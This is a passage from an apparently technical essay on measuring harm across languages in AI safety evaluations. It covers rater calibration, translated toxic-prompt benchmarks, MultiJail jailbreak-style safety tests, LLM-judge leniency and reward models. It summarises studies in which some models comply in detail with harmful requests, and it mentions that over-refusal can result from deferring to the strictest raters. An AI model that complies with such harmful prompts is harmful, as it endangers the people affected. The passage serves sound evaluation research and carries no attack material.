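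Researchers who calibrate ratings treat them as measurements of the output. If a score changes with the rater, part of it reflects the rater. Licht and colleagues applied this view to translation quality by subtracting each evaluator's deviation on a shared set of sentences. A developer who skips this step may spend the safety budget on the language with the strictest raters.

Each side can go wrong on the same data. Suppose a developer blocks outputs with an average harm of 3.0 or more. Group B's raters are 0.5 stricter about everything, and the religious joke really is 1.5 more harmful in their country:

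| Output | Rating by A | Rating by B | B minus the average gap | Actual harm in B's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Harsh diet advice | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Swearing | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Joke about a religion | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

If the developer leaves group B's ratings unadjusted, its users lose diet advice that should have been allowed. If the developer subtracts the average gap of about 0.9, those users see a joke that should have been blocked. Subtracting the median gap of 0.5 would avoid both errors here, but this again requires assuming that most of the outputs are equally harmful in both countries.

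Both sides can allow exceptions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement comes from careless raters or badly designed tasks, and that researchers need better ways to distinguish it from disagreement based on sincere belief. Someone who calibrates ratings can likewise keep a difference between topics. The model for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus allows this when a rater's strictness depends on the target.

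*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) offers an index for finding groups with a distinct perspective. It divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. In D3CODE, the index was 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the Sinosphere. But shared strictness can also raise the index, because it usually lowers a group's agreement with everyone else without lowering agreement among its members. The index can help an evaluator decide which groups to study separately, but it can't show whether their differences are signal or error.

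### When separate results are enough

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the dispute by reporting each population's ratings separately. This works when the decision concerns only one population, such as when a company has the same Indian raters compare two chatbots for India. A local team can also block whatever most of its own raters call unsafe without knowing how American raters would judge it.

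Separate results for each population aren't enough when someone has to combine them, for example to divide a safety budget between languages or train one model for everybody. One rule is to treat an item as unsafe if a majority in any population does. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that under such a standard, leaving out a cultural group would make datasets miss roughly 10% of items. But the rule also lets the strictest population overrule the others, whether its strictness comes from its values or from how it uses the scale. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that calls an item unsafe could lead to censorship and to models that refuse too much. Davani and colleagues caution that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't mean it needs a different moderation policy.

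Reporting results separately for each population also requires enough raters in each one, which is expensive. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether small language models could instead predict each cultural group's verdict. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe. They were more useful for finding comments that only one group would consider unsafe. An evaluator could therefore have a few people rate everything and send the comments that a model flags to larger panels in each country.

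## RTP-LX: translated texts and bilingual raters as links

All raters in DICES and D3CODE read English, so they could rate the same items. When the outputs are in Tamil and Zulu, shared items require translation, and shared raters have to read both languages. A translated output links the two groups of raters only if translation leaves it equally harmful, and a bilingual rater links them only if that person applies the same thresholds in both languages.

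### Toxic prompts in 28 languages

In *RTP-LX* (2024), de Wynter, Watts and colleagues describe a dataset of about 1,100 toxic prompts and completions in each of 28 languages. They started from 1,000 English prompts that an earlier project took from Reddit. One professional translator per language adapted these prompts, replacing American references with local equivalents where necessary. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture. The researchers don't know how many prompts the translators changed this way.

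Three other professionals per language then rated the material. They scored overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven narrower harms, such as insults and microaggressions, from 1 to 3. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.62 (±0.2) between pairs of annotators. Each pair read the same language, so kappa doesn't show whether the Thai and Polish annotators have similar thresholds. All the annotators received the same statement of values, but they were to use their own judgment and consult the statement only when in doubt.

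De Wynter and colleagues don't use the adapted prompts to correct for strictness, but an evaluator could. If the Thai annotators rated these prompts 0.4 higher on average than the English annotators did, the difference would estimate how much stricter the Thai annotators are. Three raters are enough for this correction if the same three also judge the outputs under test, though their ratings are weak evidence about Thai people in general.

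The weak point is the use of a single translator for each language. A translator who likes strong swear words will make all 1,000 prompts more toxic, and adding more prompts won't average this out. The versions may differ in this way. De Wynter and colleagues checked the toxic prompts against a published list of toxic words that covers all the languages, and the share containing a listed word ranged from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. The translators may have differed in bluntness, insults may take different forms in different languages, or the list may work better for some languages.

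For every language except English, the dataset also has culture-specific prompts, usually 50 to 100. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English and likely to lead to something offensive to a native speaker. In Thailand, where criticizing the royal family can have legal consequences, even a question about the role of a monarch can qualify.

Local prompts can't link the languages because they have no counterpart in other languages, but the adapted prompts can still put their ratings on a common scale. If the Thai annotators are 0.4 stricter than the English annotators on the adapted prompts and give the local prompts an average of 3.4, the corrected average is 3.0. This assumes that the Thai annotators are as strict about the monarchy as they are about insults from Reddit, which is doubtful given how much strictness varied with the topic in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

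### Adapted and native items in LinguaSafe

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 45,000 translated, adapted and native items in 12 languages. Each item has a severity level from L0, for harmless prompts that look risky, to L3, for severe crimes or a high risk of harm. Four language models generated the initial levels, and people reviewed and revised them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among annotators, and 0.89 between the revised labels and purely human ones on a sample of 500 items.

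The project shows how much work a usable translation takes. In samples, ordinary translation by a language model had error rates of 71% for Bengali and 36% for Malay. After a model checked for errors and revised the text to suit the purpose of the test, human inspectors found errors in 12% of the Bengali sample and 3% of the Malay sample.

Random errors mostly add noise to a link, but LinguaSafe's instructions also bias it in one direction, because they allowed an adapted prompt to become more harmful than the original but never less. The rule makes sense for a safety test, since a softened prompt might no longer test anything. But it makes the prompts worse anchors, because any harm it adds will look like strictness in the raters who read the adapted versions.

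The native items avoid this problem but can't serve as a link. They also may not be comparable across languages, because Ning and colleagues used two safety classifiers to find harmful texts from forums and social media. If a classifier detects only blatant abuse in Bengali, the Bengali items will be more blatant than those in other languages.

Differences in labeling can also affect the scores of the models being tested. In one task, a model must identify unsafe prompts. For scoring, an L3 prompt counts as 1 (fully unsafe), L2 as 0.8, L1 as 0.6 and L0 as 0. The largest step is between L0 and L1, and L1 includes controversial topics on which cultures differ. If the Hungarian reviewers put more of these topics in L1 than the English reviewers do, a model that labels them safe will score worse in Hungarian. GPT-4o's overall vulnerability score, where lower is better, was 15.6 in English and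 30.5 in Hungarian. Such a large gap probably reflects more than labeling, but we can't tell how much more from the labels.

### How educational testing links languages

Testing agencies have worked on this problem for decades, with the roles of people and texts reversed. They want to compare students, but a translated question may be harder or easier than the original. *Cross-Language Test Equating*, a note on linking English and Spanish tests, points out that a translated question's difficulty is unknown even when the original's is known.

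Equating, which makes scores from two tests interchangeable, requires common content. Since a translated question is not strictly the same question, specialists speak of the weaker "linking" instead. Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025), in *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, describe three designs that Sireci set out in 1997:

- Separate groups each take the test in their own language, and translated questions connect them.
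- Researchers match people across languages on something external, such as socioeconomic status.
- Bilingual people take both versions, or a random one of the two.

Researchers have rarely used the second design, because traits that mean the same thing in both populations are hard to find. For harm ratings, the design would require assuming that a Kenyan and a Korean of the same age and education are equally strict.

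Israel's university entrance test uses the first design. Its developers write it in Hebrew and adapt it into five other languages. They translate the mathematics questions, but write new vocabulary and analogy questions in each language because these don't work in translation. Translated questions that show no DIF then link the versions, as the adapted prompts in RTP-LX could link the local ones.

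The developers also require the difficulties of the linking questions to correlate above 0.80 across languages. Like the search for DIF, this check can find individual questions that changed in translation, but not a change that affects every question equally. Sireci and co-authors call it "somewhat circular" to justify a link by screening for DIF.

Even a perfect translation can change a question. The word for "crescent" is common in French, because of the pastry, and in Arabic, because of the symbol of Islam, but it is less common in English, so a question about a crescent moon is harder in English. Similarly, the closest equivalent of a swear word may be milder or stronger than the original.

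Rapp and Allalouf measured how stable the Israeli links were. The verbal test had pairs of parallel sections. Because the same people took both sections in a pair, the researchers could link them within one language. They could also link them through Hebrew, using translated questions. In the first language they examined, the discrepancies from linking across languages were about ten times as large as those from linking within the language. An evaluator who calculates a standard error only from the number of raters and outputs may therefore be far too confident in a link that depends on translation.

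Ong and Sireci tried the bilingual design with ninth-graders in Malaysia, who took a mathematics test in both Malay and English. Seven of the 40 questions showed differential item functioning (DIF). Scores needed a two-point adjustment between languages with those questions included, and one point without them. Studies that use bilingual people therefore still need to examine individual items.

### Whether bilingual people judge alike in both languages

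Bilingual raters resemble V-Dem's bridge coders, except that they change language as well as country. As with bridge coders, a rater who is equally strict in both languages does not bias the comparison. The link fails if raters' strictness changes with the language, or if they see the outputs in one language differently from the people who live where it is spoken. For example, a bilingual person living abroad may not worry about a law that makes a joke dangerous in their home country. Local raters who do worry about it would then look too strict.

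Many studies have tested whether language changes moral judgment. In 2014, Costa and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. More of them were willing to do it when they read the question in a foreign language.

Later studies mostly support a small effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. Using a foreign language increased the preference for saving more people by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, in which a person causes harm directly. For judgments of everyday behavior, which are closer to harm ratings, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant. In dilemmas with less direct harm, the effect appeared when people answered on a scale with several points (0.27),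 as in most harm ratings, but not when they answered yes or no (0.05).

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*. They gave 14 dilemmas to 255 Chinese speakers who also knew English. Participants chose to sacrifice one person to save several in 57.1% of cases in English and 55.3% in Chinese, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

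The evidence conflicts on whether recruiting fluent raters solves the problem. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice. Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, report that proficiency did not change the foreign language effect, but the similarity of the two languages did.

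Most of these studies asked people what they would do, but a harm rater judges what someone else has said or done. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) came closer to that task in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, a study in Tanzania. They told 103 native speakers of Chagga about a man who sacrificed one villager to save five from a stampede. Participants who heard the story in Swahili, their second language, rated the man's morality 1.15 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who heard it in Chagga (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.80). A proportional difference on a five-point scale would be about half a point.

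The translations may explain part of this difference. One interpreter translated the stories into both languages, and nobody checked the translations independently, so the man may have sounded better in the Swahili version. Every story was also about a sacrifice that saved more people, so the result could mean that people are more lenient in a foreign language or that they care more about how many people are saved.

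Insults may also have less force in a rater's second language. Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason reported in 2003 that taboo words and reprimands produced stronger bodily reactions in people's first language than in their second. A weaker reaction doesn't necessarily lower the rating, because a rater can know that a word is offensive without feeling it. In Phutane and Vashistha's study of ableism, Indian participants rated comments in Hindi and English similarly.

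Language affects answers to ordinary questionnaires too. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) randomly assigned students in 14 countries a questionnaire in English or their own language. She looked only at topics on which a country's students differed from British students. The language changed the answers in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values, but in only 5 of 21 about why students chose their courses. She standardized each person's answers before comparing them, so a general habit of choosing high or low numbers can't explain these differences.

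*Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005), a larger study of 3,419 students in 24 countries, found that differences between countries were smaller in English than in native languages on 64 of 68 questions, and significantly smaller on 58. Harzing's explanation is that people partly adapt to the culture of the language they are using. Her 2006 study of 26 countries found more middle answers in English and more extreme answers in native languages. If bilingual raters judge English outputs more as English-speaking raters do, their ratings will understate how far English-speaking raters differ from raters in the bilingual raters' own country.

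None of these studies measured thresholds for harmful model outputs. If harm ratings have a standard deviation of one point, effects of 0.12 to 0.32 standard deviations would shift them by 0.12 to 0.32 points. These shifts are small compared with the disagreement between individual raters, but the largest could erase or double a harm gap of 0.3 points.

### When the two links disagree

Because the two links depend on different assumptions, an evaluator can use each to check the other. Suppose again that group A's raters give the language-A outputs an average rating of 2.0 and group B's raters give the language-B outputs an average of 3.0.

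For the first link, a translator puts 200 other language-A outputs into language B. Group A rates the originals 2.5 on average, and group B rates the translations 3.1. Group B appears to be 0.6 stricter, and correcting for this reduces the harm gap from 1.0 to 0.4.

For the second link, bilingual raters judge the two original sets. They give the language-A outputs 2.2, which is 0.2 stricter than group A, and the language-B outputs 2.9, which is 0.1 more lenient than group B. Group B therefore appears to be only 0.3 stricter than group A, and the harm gap is 0.7.

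If each estimate of strictness has an independent standard error of 0.08, their difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.11. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, and at least one assumption must be false. Write m for the harm that the outputs gain when they move into language B, whether from the translator's wording or from local conditions. Write d for how much stricter the bilingual raters are in language B than in language A. Then

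strictness difference from translations = true difference + m,

strictness difference from bilingual raters = true difference − d.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m + d = 0.3. Many combinations fit:

| Explanation | m | d | True strictness difference | True harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs became more harmful | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The bilingual raters are stricter in B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
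| Both, equally | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The outputs became much more harmful, and the bilingual raters are more lenient in B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the true gap lies outside the range of the two estimates. Both links can also give the same wrong estimate. If translation adds 0.3 and the bilingual raters are 0.3 more lenient in language B, both links overstate group B's strictness by 0.3. This could realistically happen if the translators follow a rule like LinguaSafe's and language B is the raters' second language.

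A cheaper way to find m + d is to have bilingual raters judge the same outputs in both languages. The Tanzanian study did something similar, so its result could come from the translation or from the participants. Each rater should see only one version of each output, chosen at random, because someone who sees both may remember their first answer and repeat it.

Translating in both directions helps to separate the explanations. Suppose group B is 0.3 stricter than group A, and the translator makes every text 0.3 more harmful. With outputs translated from A to B, group B looks 0.6 stricter, as before. With outputs translated from B to A, group A reads the harsher versions, and the groups look equally strict. The average of the two results is 0.3, which is the true difference and matches the estimate from the bilingual raters. If both directions instead give 0.6, the translator's wording is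 probably not the explanation. The texts may be more harmful in group B's country, or the bilingual raters may be stricter in language B.

The evaluator can test the second possibility by recruiting native speakers of each language. If people are more lenient in a foreign language, each group will be more lenient in the other group's native language. This effect cancels out if the groups are the same size and the effect is equally strong in both. The adaptation that Harzing describes would not cancel out, because it depends on the language itself and could shift both groups' ratings in the same direction.

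If the links still disagree after these checks, the evaluator should report both harm gaps, 0.4 and 0.7. Averaging them to 0.55 would be right only if m and d were equal.

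## MultiJail: separating the model from the language and the prompt

When many models answer the same translated prompts, an evaluator can compare models and prompts as well as languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such data to separate how much the model, the prompt and the language each contribute to safety failures. Their prompts came from MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 English prompts on subjects such as theft, weapons and self-harm, with translations into nine other languages. They tested 16 models from five developers, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, for 61 configurations in all.

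Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million answers. A single LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored them from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such failure rates can be compared only if they stand for comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately. They criticize a study that counted one attack as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, but gave a rival attack a single try. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

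MultiJail largely meets the first condition, because every language has the same prompts, settings and number of tries. Whether it meets the second depends on the translations and the judge. "Safe" also means little more than "refused" here. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless, and refusing those also counts as safe.

### Splitting a failure into five parts

Zhang and colleagues use an item response model in which the models are the test-takers and the prompts are the questions. For model j, prompt i and language L,

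probability of a safe answer = σ(a(i) · [θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The other terms are:

- θ(j) is the model's robustness, its general tendency to answer safely.
- δ(j, L) is the change in that model's robustness when the language is L.
- β(i) is the hardness of the prompt in English.
- γ(L) is the difficulty of the language, which applies to every prompt and every model.
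- τ(i, L) is the prompt-by-language gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. It is a form of DIF.
- a(i) describes how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weaker ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero. Suppose a(i) is 1, a model has a robustness of 1.5 and a prompt has a hardness of −0.5. The difference is 2.0, so the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. In Swahili, the model might lose 0.2 of its robustness, while the language adds 0.3 to the difficulty and the prompt's own gap adds 0.7. The difference falls to 0.8, so the model answers safely 69% of the time.

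The answers alone do not determine how much each of the three Swahili terms contributes. The predictions stay the same if we add 0.5 to the language term and subtract 0.5 from every prompt's Swahili gap, or if we add 0.5 to both the language term and every model's change in Swahili.

The researchers use anchor prompts to address the first ambiguity, but these can't resolve the second. Only prior assumptions can decide whether Swahili is a harder language or every model is less robust in it. In the fitted statistical model, the average change in robustness outside English was −0.26, so part of any common decline was attributed to the models. Differences between models are more reliable. If one model loses 0.4 more robustness than another in Swahili, neither adjustment changes that difference.

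### Choosing 40 anchors

Zhang and colleagues first set aside prompts that models almost always or almost never answered safely. For each remaining prompt, they calculated Lord's chi-square, a statistic that measures how differently a prompt functions in English and in another language. They averaged the statistic over the nine other languages and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors.

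Choosing the anchors is partly circular, because telling whether a prompt is harder in Thai than in English requires a common scale for the two languages, and the anchors are supposed to provide that scale. Suppose two thirds of the prompts became 0.5 harder in Thai and the rest stayed the same. The unchanged prompts would look 0.5 easier in Thai on a provisional scale that follows the majority, and the procedure would choose its anchors from the prompts that had changed.

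Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) write in *Anchor Point Selection* that with real data there is no way to check whether anchor selection worked. Chen and colleagues add that when analysts choose anchors from the data, later significance tests may have higher error rates than stated, because the tests don't account for the uncertainty in that choice.

Zhang and colleagues made two checks. They first ran two older tests for DIF that match models on their total scores and need no item response scale. On the main test, the anchors had a median DIF statistic of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other candidates, but the test still flagged the average anchor for one kind of DIF in three of the nine languages. The older tests are also not fully independent. Wallin and Huang explain that the total score serves as the anchor in these tests, so a change that affects most prompts would distort their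 results too.

The second check was a simulation with the same numbers of models, prompts and languages, in which the researchers decided which prompts had gaps. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had a gap and so should not have been anchors.

| Prompts with a gap | Equally many harder and easier | All harder | Gaps resampled from the real estimates | Anchors chosen at random |
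|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% | 50% |

The procedure works well when the gaps cancel out. When half the prompts are harder in the other language and none are easier, it does worse than picking anchors at random.

Of the gaps estimated from the real data, 59% are positive and 41% are negative, but these estimates depend on the chosen anchors. If all the true gaps were positive and the anchors came from the affected prompts, the unaffected prompts would appear to have negative gaps, and the estimates would still look balanced. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the simulation with resampled gaps a self-consistency check.

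They also gave the gaps a "horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most gaps are close to zero but allows a few to be very large. The anchors got a tighter prior around zero, which still let them deviate slightly. With the horseshoe, the absolute correlation across languages between the language term and the average gap was 0.08, compared with 0.19 under an ordinary normal prior. The two terms are therefore less correlated, but only because the prior assigns whatever affects most prompts in a language to the language term. If a translator made every Javanese prompt a little more innocent, the model would estimate Javanese to be an easier language.

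### Models that are least safe in English

Earlier studies had found that safety training works worst in languages with little training data. In this test, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the more informative count is 6 of 16 models. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

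On XSafety, a separate benchmark, the pattern again appeared in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than before, so which developer's models are least safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

A model can't give a dangerous answer to a question it doesn't understand. To see whether this explained the results, the researchers had a second language model check Grok's answers in English, Javanese, Swahili and Bengali for signs of incomprehension. It found them in about 2% of answers, and excluding those answers changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point.

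### What lies behind the largest gaps

Mistranslation appears to explain little of the prompt-by-language gaps. Automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated the 945 translations into their languages, and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the gaps.

However, bad translations were rare, which keeps such correlations low even if each bad translation has a large effect. The native speakers considered 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible. These had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of them were among the 50 translations with the largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. One of the six turned a request about illegal drugs into a question about medicine.

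Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had very large gaps despite a perfect translation, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The speakers did not examine prompts with small gaps for comparison, so it is unclear whether 12 in 30 is unusually many. A benchmark written in English may mention American institutions throughout, including in prompts with small gaps.

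Zhang and colleagues also report that large gaps are more common for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. The result for theft depends heavily on one prompt, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft average 4.0, the highest of any category. The 11 from other prompts average 2.1, near the bottom of the category ranking.

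If a prompt looks unusual in seven languages, the unusual version may be the English one. Suppose the prompt's difficulty is 0 in English and 3 in both Swahili and Bengali. With English as the reference, Swahili and Bengali each have a gap of 3, so an evaluator would look for problems in those languages. With Swahili as the reference, Bengali has no gap and English has a gap of −3, which suggests that something about the English wording makes models refuse.

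The researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. The lists of the 100 largest gaps from two different references had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.38, or about 55 shared entries, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The lists clearly contain real information, but nearly half the entries on one list are missing from another. The number of configurations that were least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22.

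### Matching on one ability or several

The gaps also depend on the assumption that each model has a single robustness trait. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a factor analysis, which estimates how many traits are needed to explain the answers. In MultiJail, the first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required. In XSafety, it was only 3.3 times as large.

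*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of another benchmark, illustrates why this matters. The researchers analyzed how 81 models answered 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in English. They looked for prompts with DIF between developers, meaning prompts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models answered safely at different rates even when the models had the same estimated ability to refuse.

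With models matched on one overall ability, the main test flagged 13 prompts and a second test flagged 17. Matching models separately on three kinds of prompt (direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text) reduced these counts to one and two. Matching within seven subject areas instead gave counts of two and five.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 300 direct requests and 100 copyright requests:

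| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on direct requests | 80% | 70% |
| Safe on copyright requests | 40% | 70% |
| Safe overall | 70% | 70% |

If we match models on the overall score, A's models look 30 points worse on every copyright prompt and 10 points better on everything else, so many prompts may show DIF. If we match them on copyright scores alone, models from the two developers may behave identically on each copyright prompt. A's models still reproduce more protected text, but the difference now appears in the estimated abilities rather than in the prompts. Stewart and colleagues likewise warn that their narrower ability estimates can absorb real differences between developers, and that groups of 21 and 11 related models are small.

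The same thing can happen with languages. If models become less robust in Javanese mainly on weapons prompts, the MultiJail decomposition will represent this as a set of gaps for weapons prompts. A statistical model with a separate robustness term for weapons could represent the same failures as a change in the models. An evaluator deciding whether to rewrite the prompts or retrain the models would reach different conclusions from the same answers, depending on which analysis they used.

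### What successful prediction shows

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts held-out answers, using a random fifth of the data. They report the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of safety to a random safe answer than to a random unsafe one. The AUC was 0.94 with the prompt-by-language gaps and 0.89 without them, so the gaps capture a pattern that also holds in the held-out data.

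When the researchers held out an entire language, the AUC was 0.875, well above the 0.70 they got by using each model's average safety rate. Including the gaps did not change the AUC, because nobody can estimate a prompt's gap in a language without data from that language. The result also provides little evidence about the language term, because the AUC depends on the order of the predictions, which a common shift barely changes. The robustness of the models and the hardness of the prompts carry over to a new language.

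Good prediction also can't establish that the labels are right. If the judge always rates a certain kind of harmful answer in Thai as harmless, a good statistical model will learn to predict that error too.

### When the judge is lenient in one language

The decomposition has no term for the judge. If GPT-5.2 is more lenient in Bengali than in English, it will call more Bengali answers safe, which will lower the language term and make Bengali look easier. The anchors can't prevent this, because the same judge labels their answers. An estimated language difficulty of 0.5 could be a real difficulty of 0.8 minus 0.3 for the judge's extra leniency.

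Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on failure rates:

measured rate = share of harmful answers caught × true rate + share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate).

In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. The same arithmetic applies to one system in two languages, so a judge's equal accuracy in both isn't enough to make the measured rates comparable.

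Judges seem more lenient in languages with less training data. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave language models professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. On safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average score varied across languages by 0.63 points on a five-point scale. It was strictest in English, Korean and Japanese and most lenient in Hindi, Hebrew and Greek. *IndicSafe* similarly found that in a sample of 400 judgments from South Asian languages, GPT-4o passed 33 unsafe answers and flagged 15 harmless ones.

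This bias could contribute to the finding that some models are least safe in English. Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, but if it shares the bias, some of the 22 configurations may not really be least safe in English, and the GPT models' problems in Swahili and Javanese are worse than they appear. However, the bias could explain why Grok and GPT show opposite patterns only if the judge treated the two developers' answers differently.

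Judge bias can also affect the prompt-by-language gaps. Zhou and colleagues found that 18.8% of the variation in centered scores came from particular items in particular languages, which a single correction per language cannot remove. In MultiJail, three LLM judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers to the prompts with the 100 largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the other answers. But over the whole dataset, the correlation between disagreement and gap size was only 0.10, so the judge is unlikely to be the main source of the gaps.

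Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against two human evaluators on 300 answers, 30 per language. Native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and Google Translate served for the other languages apart from English. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and each evaluator:

| Language | How people read the answers | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | In the original | 0.92 | 1.00 |
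| Chinese | Native speaker | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Bengali | Native speaker | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Thai | Native speaker | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Javanese | Google Translate | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Italian | Google Translate | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Vietnamese | Google Translate | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Arabic, Korean, Swahili | Google Translate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement averaged 0.75 in the three languages with native speakers and 0.91 in the six with machine translation. With 30 answers per language, the difference could be chance. But native speakers may notice things that machine translation hides, in which case the perfect scores for Swahili, Korean and Arabic are less reassuring than they look.

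*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that an automatic safety judge agreed with human raters on 100% of Korean answers to MultiJail prompts but only 70% of Swahili ones. The raters read every answer in Korean translation, so some of the judge's apparent errors in Swahili may come from the translation.

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude and Gemini models relabel 9,450 answers and found substantial agreement with GPT-5.2. The agreement is only weak evidence against a language bias, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges from different developers tend to favor the same languages.

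If Grok's true failure rate in Bengali were 22%, as in English, the judge would have had to miss 44% of the harmful Bengali answers to report 12.3%. In a sample of 30 Grok answers, that would mean about three wrong labels and a kappa of roughly 0.67, which is no worse than evaluator 1's figure for Bengali. The kappas therefore can't rule out a bias this large.

A more direct check makes such a large bias unlikely. The researchers read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English, and confirmed that the English answers complied in detail while those in low-resource languages briefly refused. A brief refusal is hard to mistake for compliance, even in machine translation. Part of the difference between English and Bengali could still come from the judge. To measure this, a Bengali speaker could read 100 random Bengali answers from Grok that GPT-5.2 had labeled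 safe. If judging errors explained the whole difference, about 11 of them would be harmful.

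## Multilingual preference data: what comparisons leave unknown

The failure rates in the MultiJail study are comparable only if the judge uses the same threshold between safe and unsafe in every language. Preference data seem to avoid this problem because a rater picks the best of two or more answers to the same prompt and doesn't have to rate any of them on a scale. Developers often use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

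### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of contests into scores. Each answer has a reward r, and

probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r(1) − r(2)),

where σ again turns a number into a probability. For harm, we can define the reward as the negative of latent harm, so that safer answers get higher rewards. If two answers have rewards of −1 and −2, raters prefer the first 73% of the time. If the rewards are −6 and −7, they also prefer it 73% of the time.

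*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model depends only on differences, so the analyst has to fix the zero of the scale by a constraint. One constraint is enough for tennis players who are all linked by matches. But preference data usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate block. The analyst can add a different constant c to the rewards for each one:

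(r(1) + c) − (r(2) + c) = r(1) − r(2).

Every choice keeps its probability, so the likelihood of the dataset stays the same. The constants can therefore also differ between languages without worsening the model's fit.

Rater strictness cancels out for the same reason. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. If a rater finds both answers one unit more harmful than other people do, the bias is the same for both and cancels. (It doesn't cancel if the rater is strict only about swearing and only one answer contains it.) But a real difference in harm between languages cancels too. If every answer in language B is one unit more harmful than its counterpart in language A, the raters' choices look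 the same in both languages.

Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network's rewards approach the true ones up to an additive constant. When each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, this constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The network still gives every answer a reward, but the raters' choices don't determine the general level of rewards for a language, so that level comes from the network's design and training.

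### Three datasets and their links

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Aya red-teaming |
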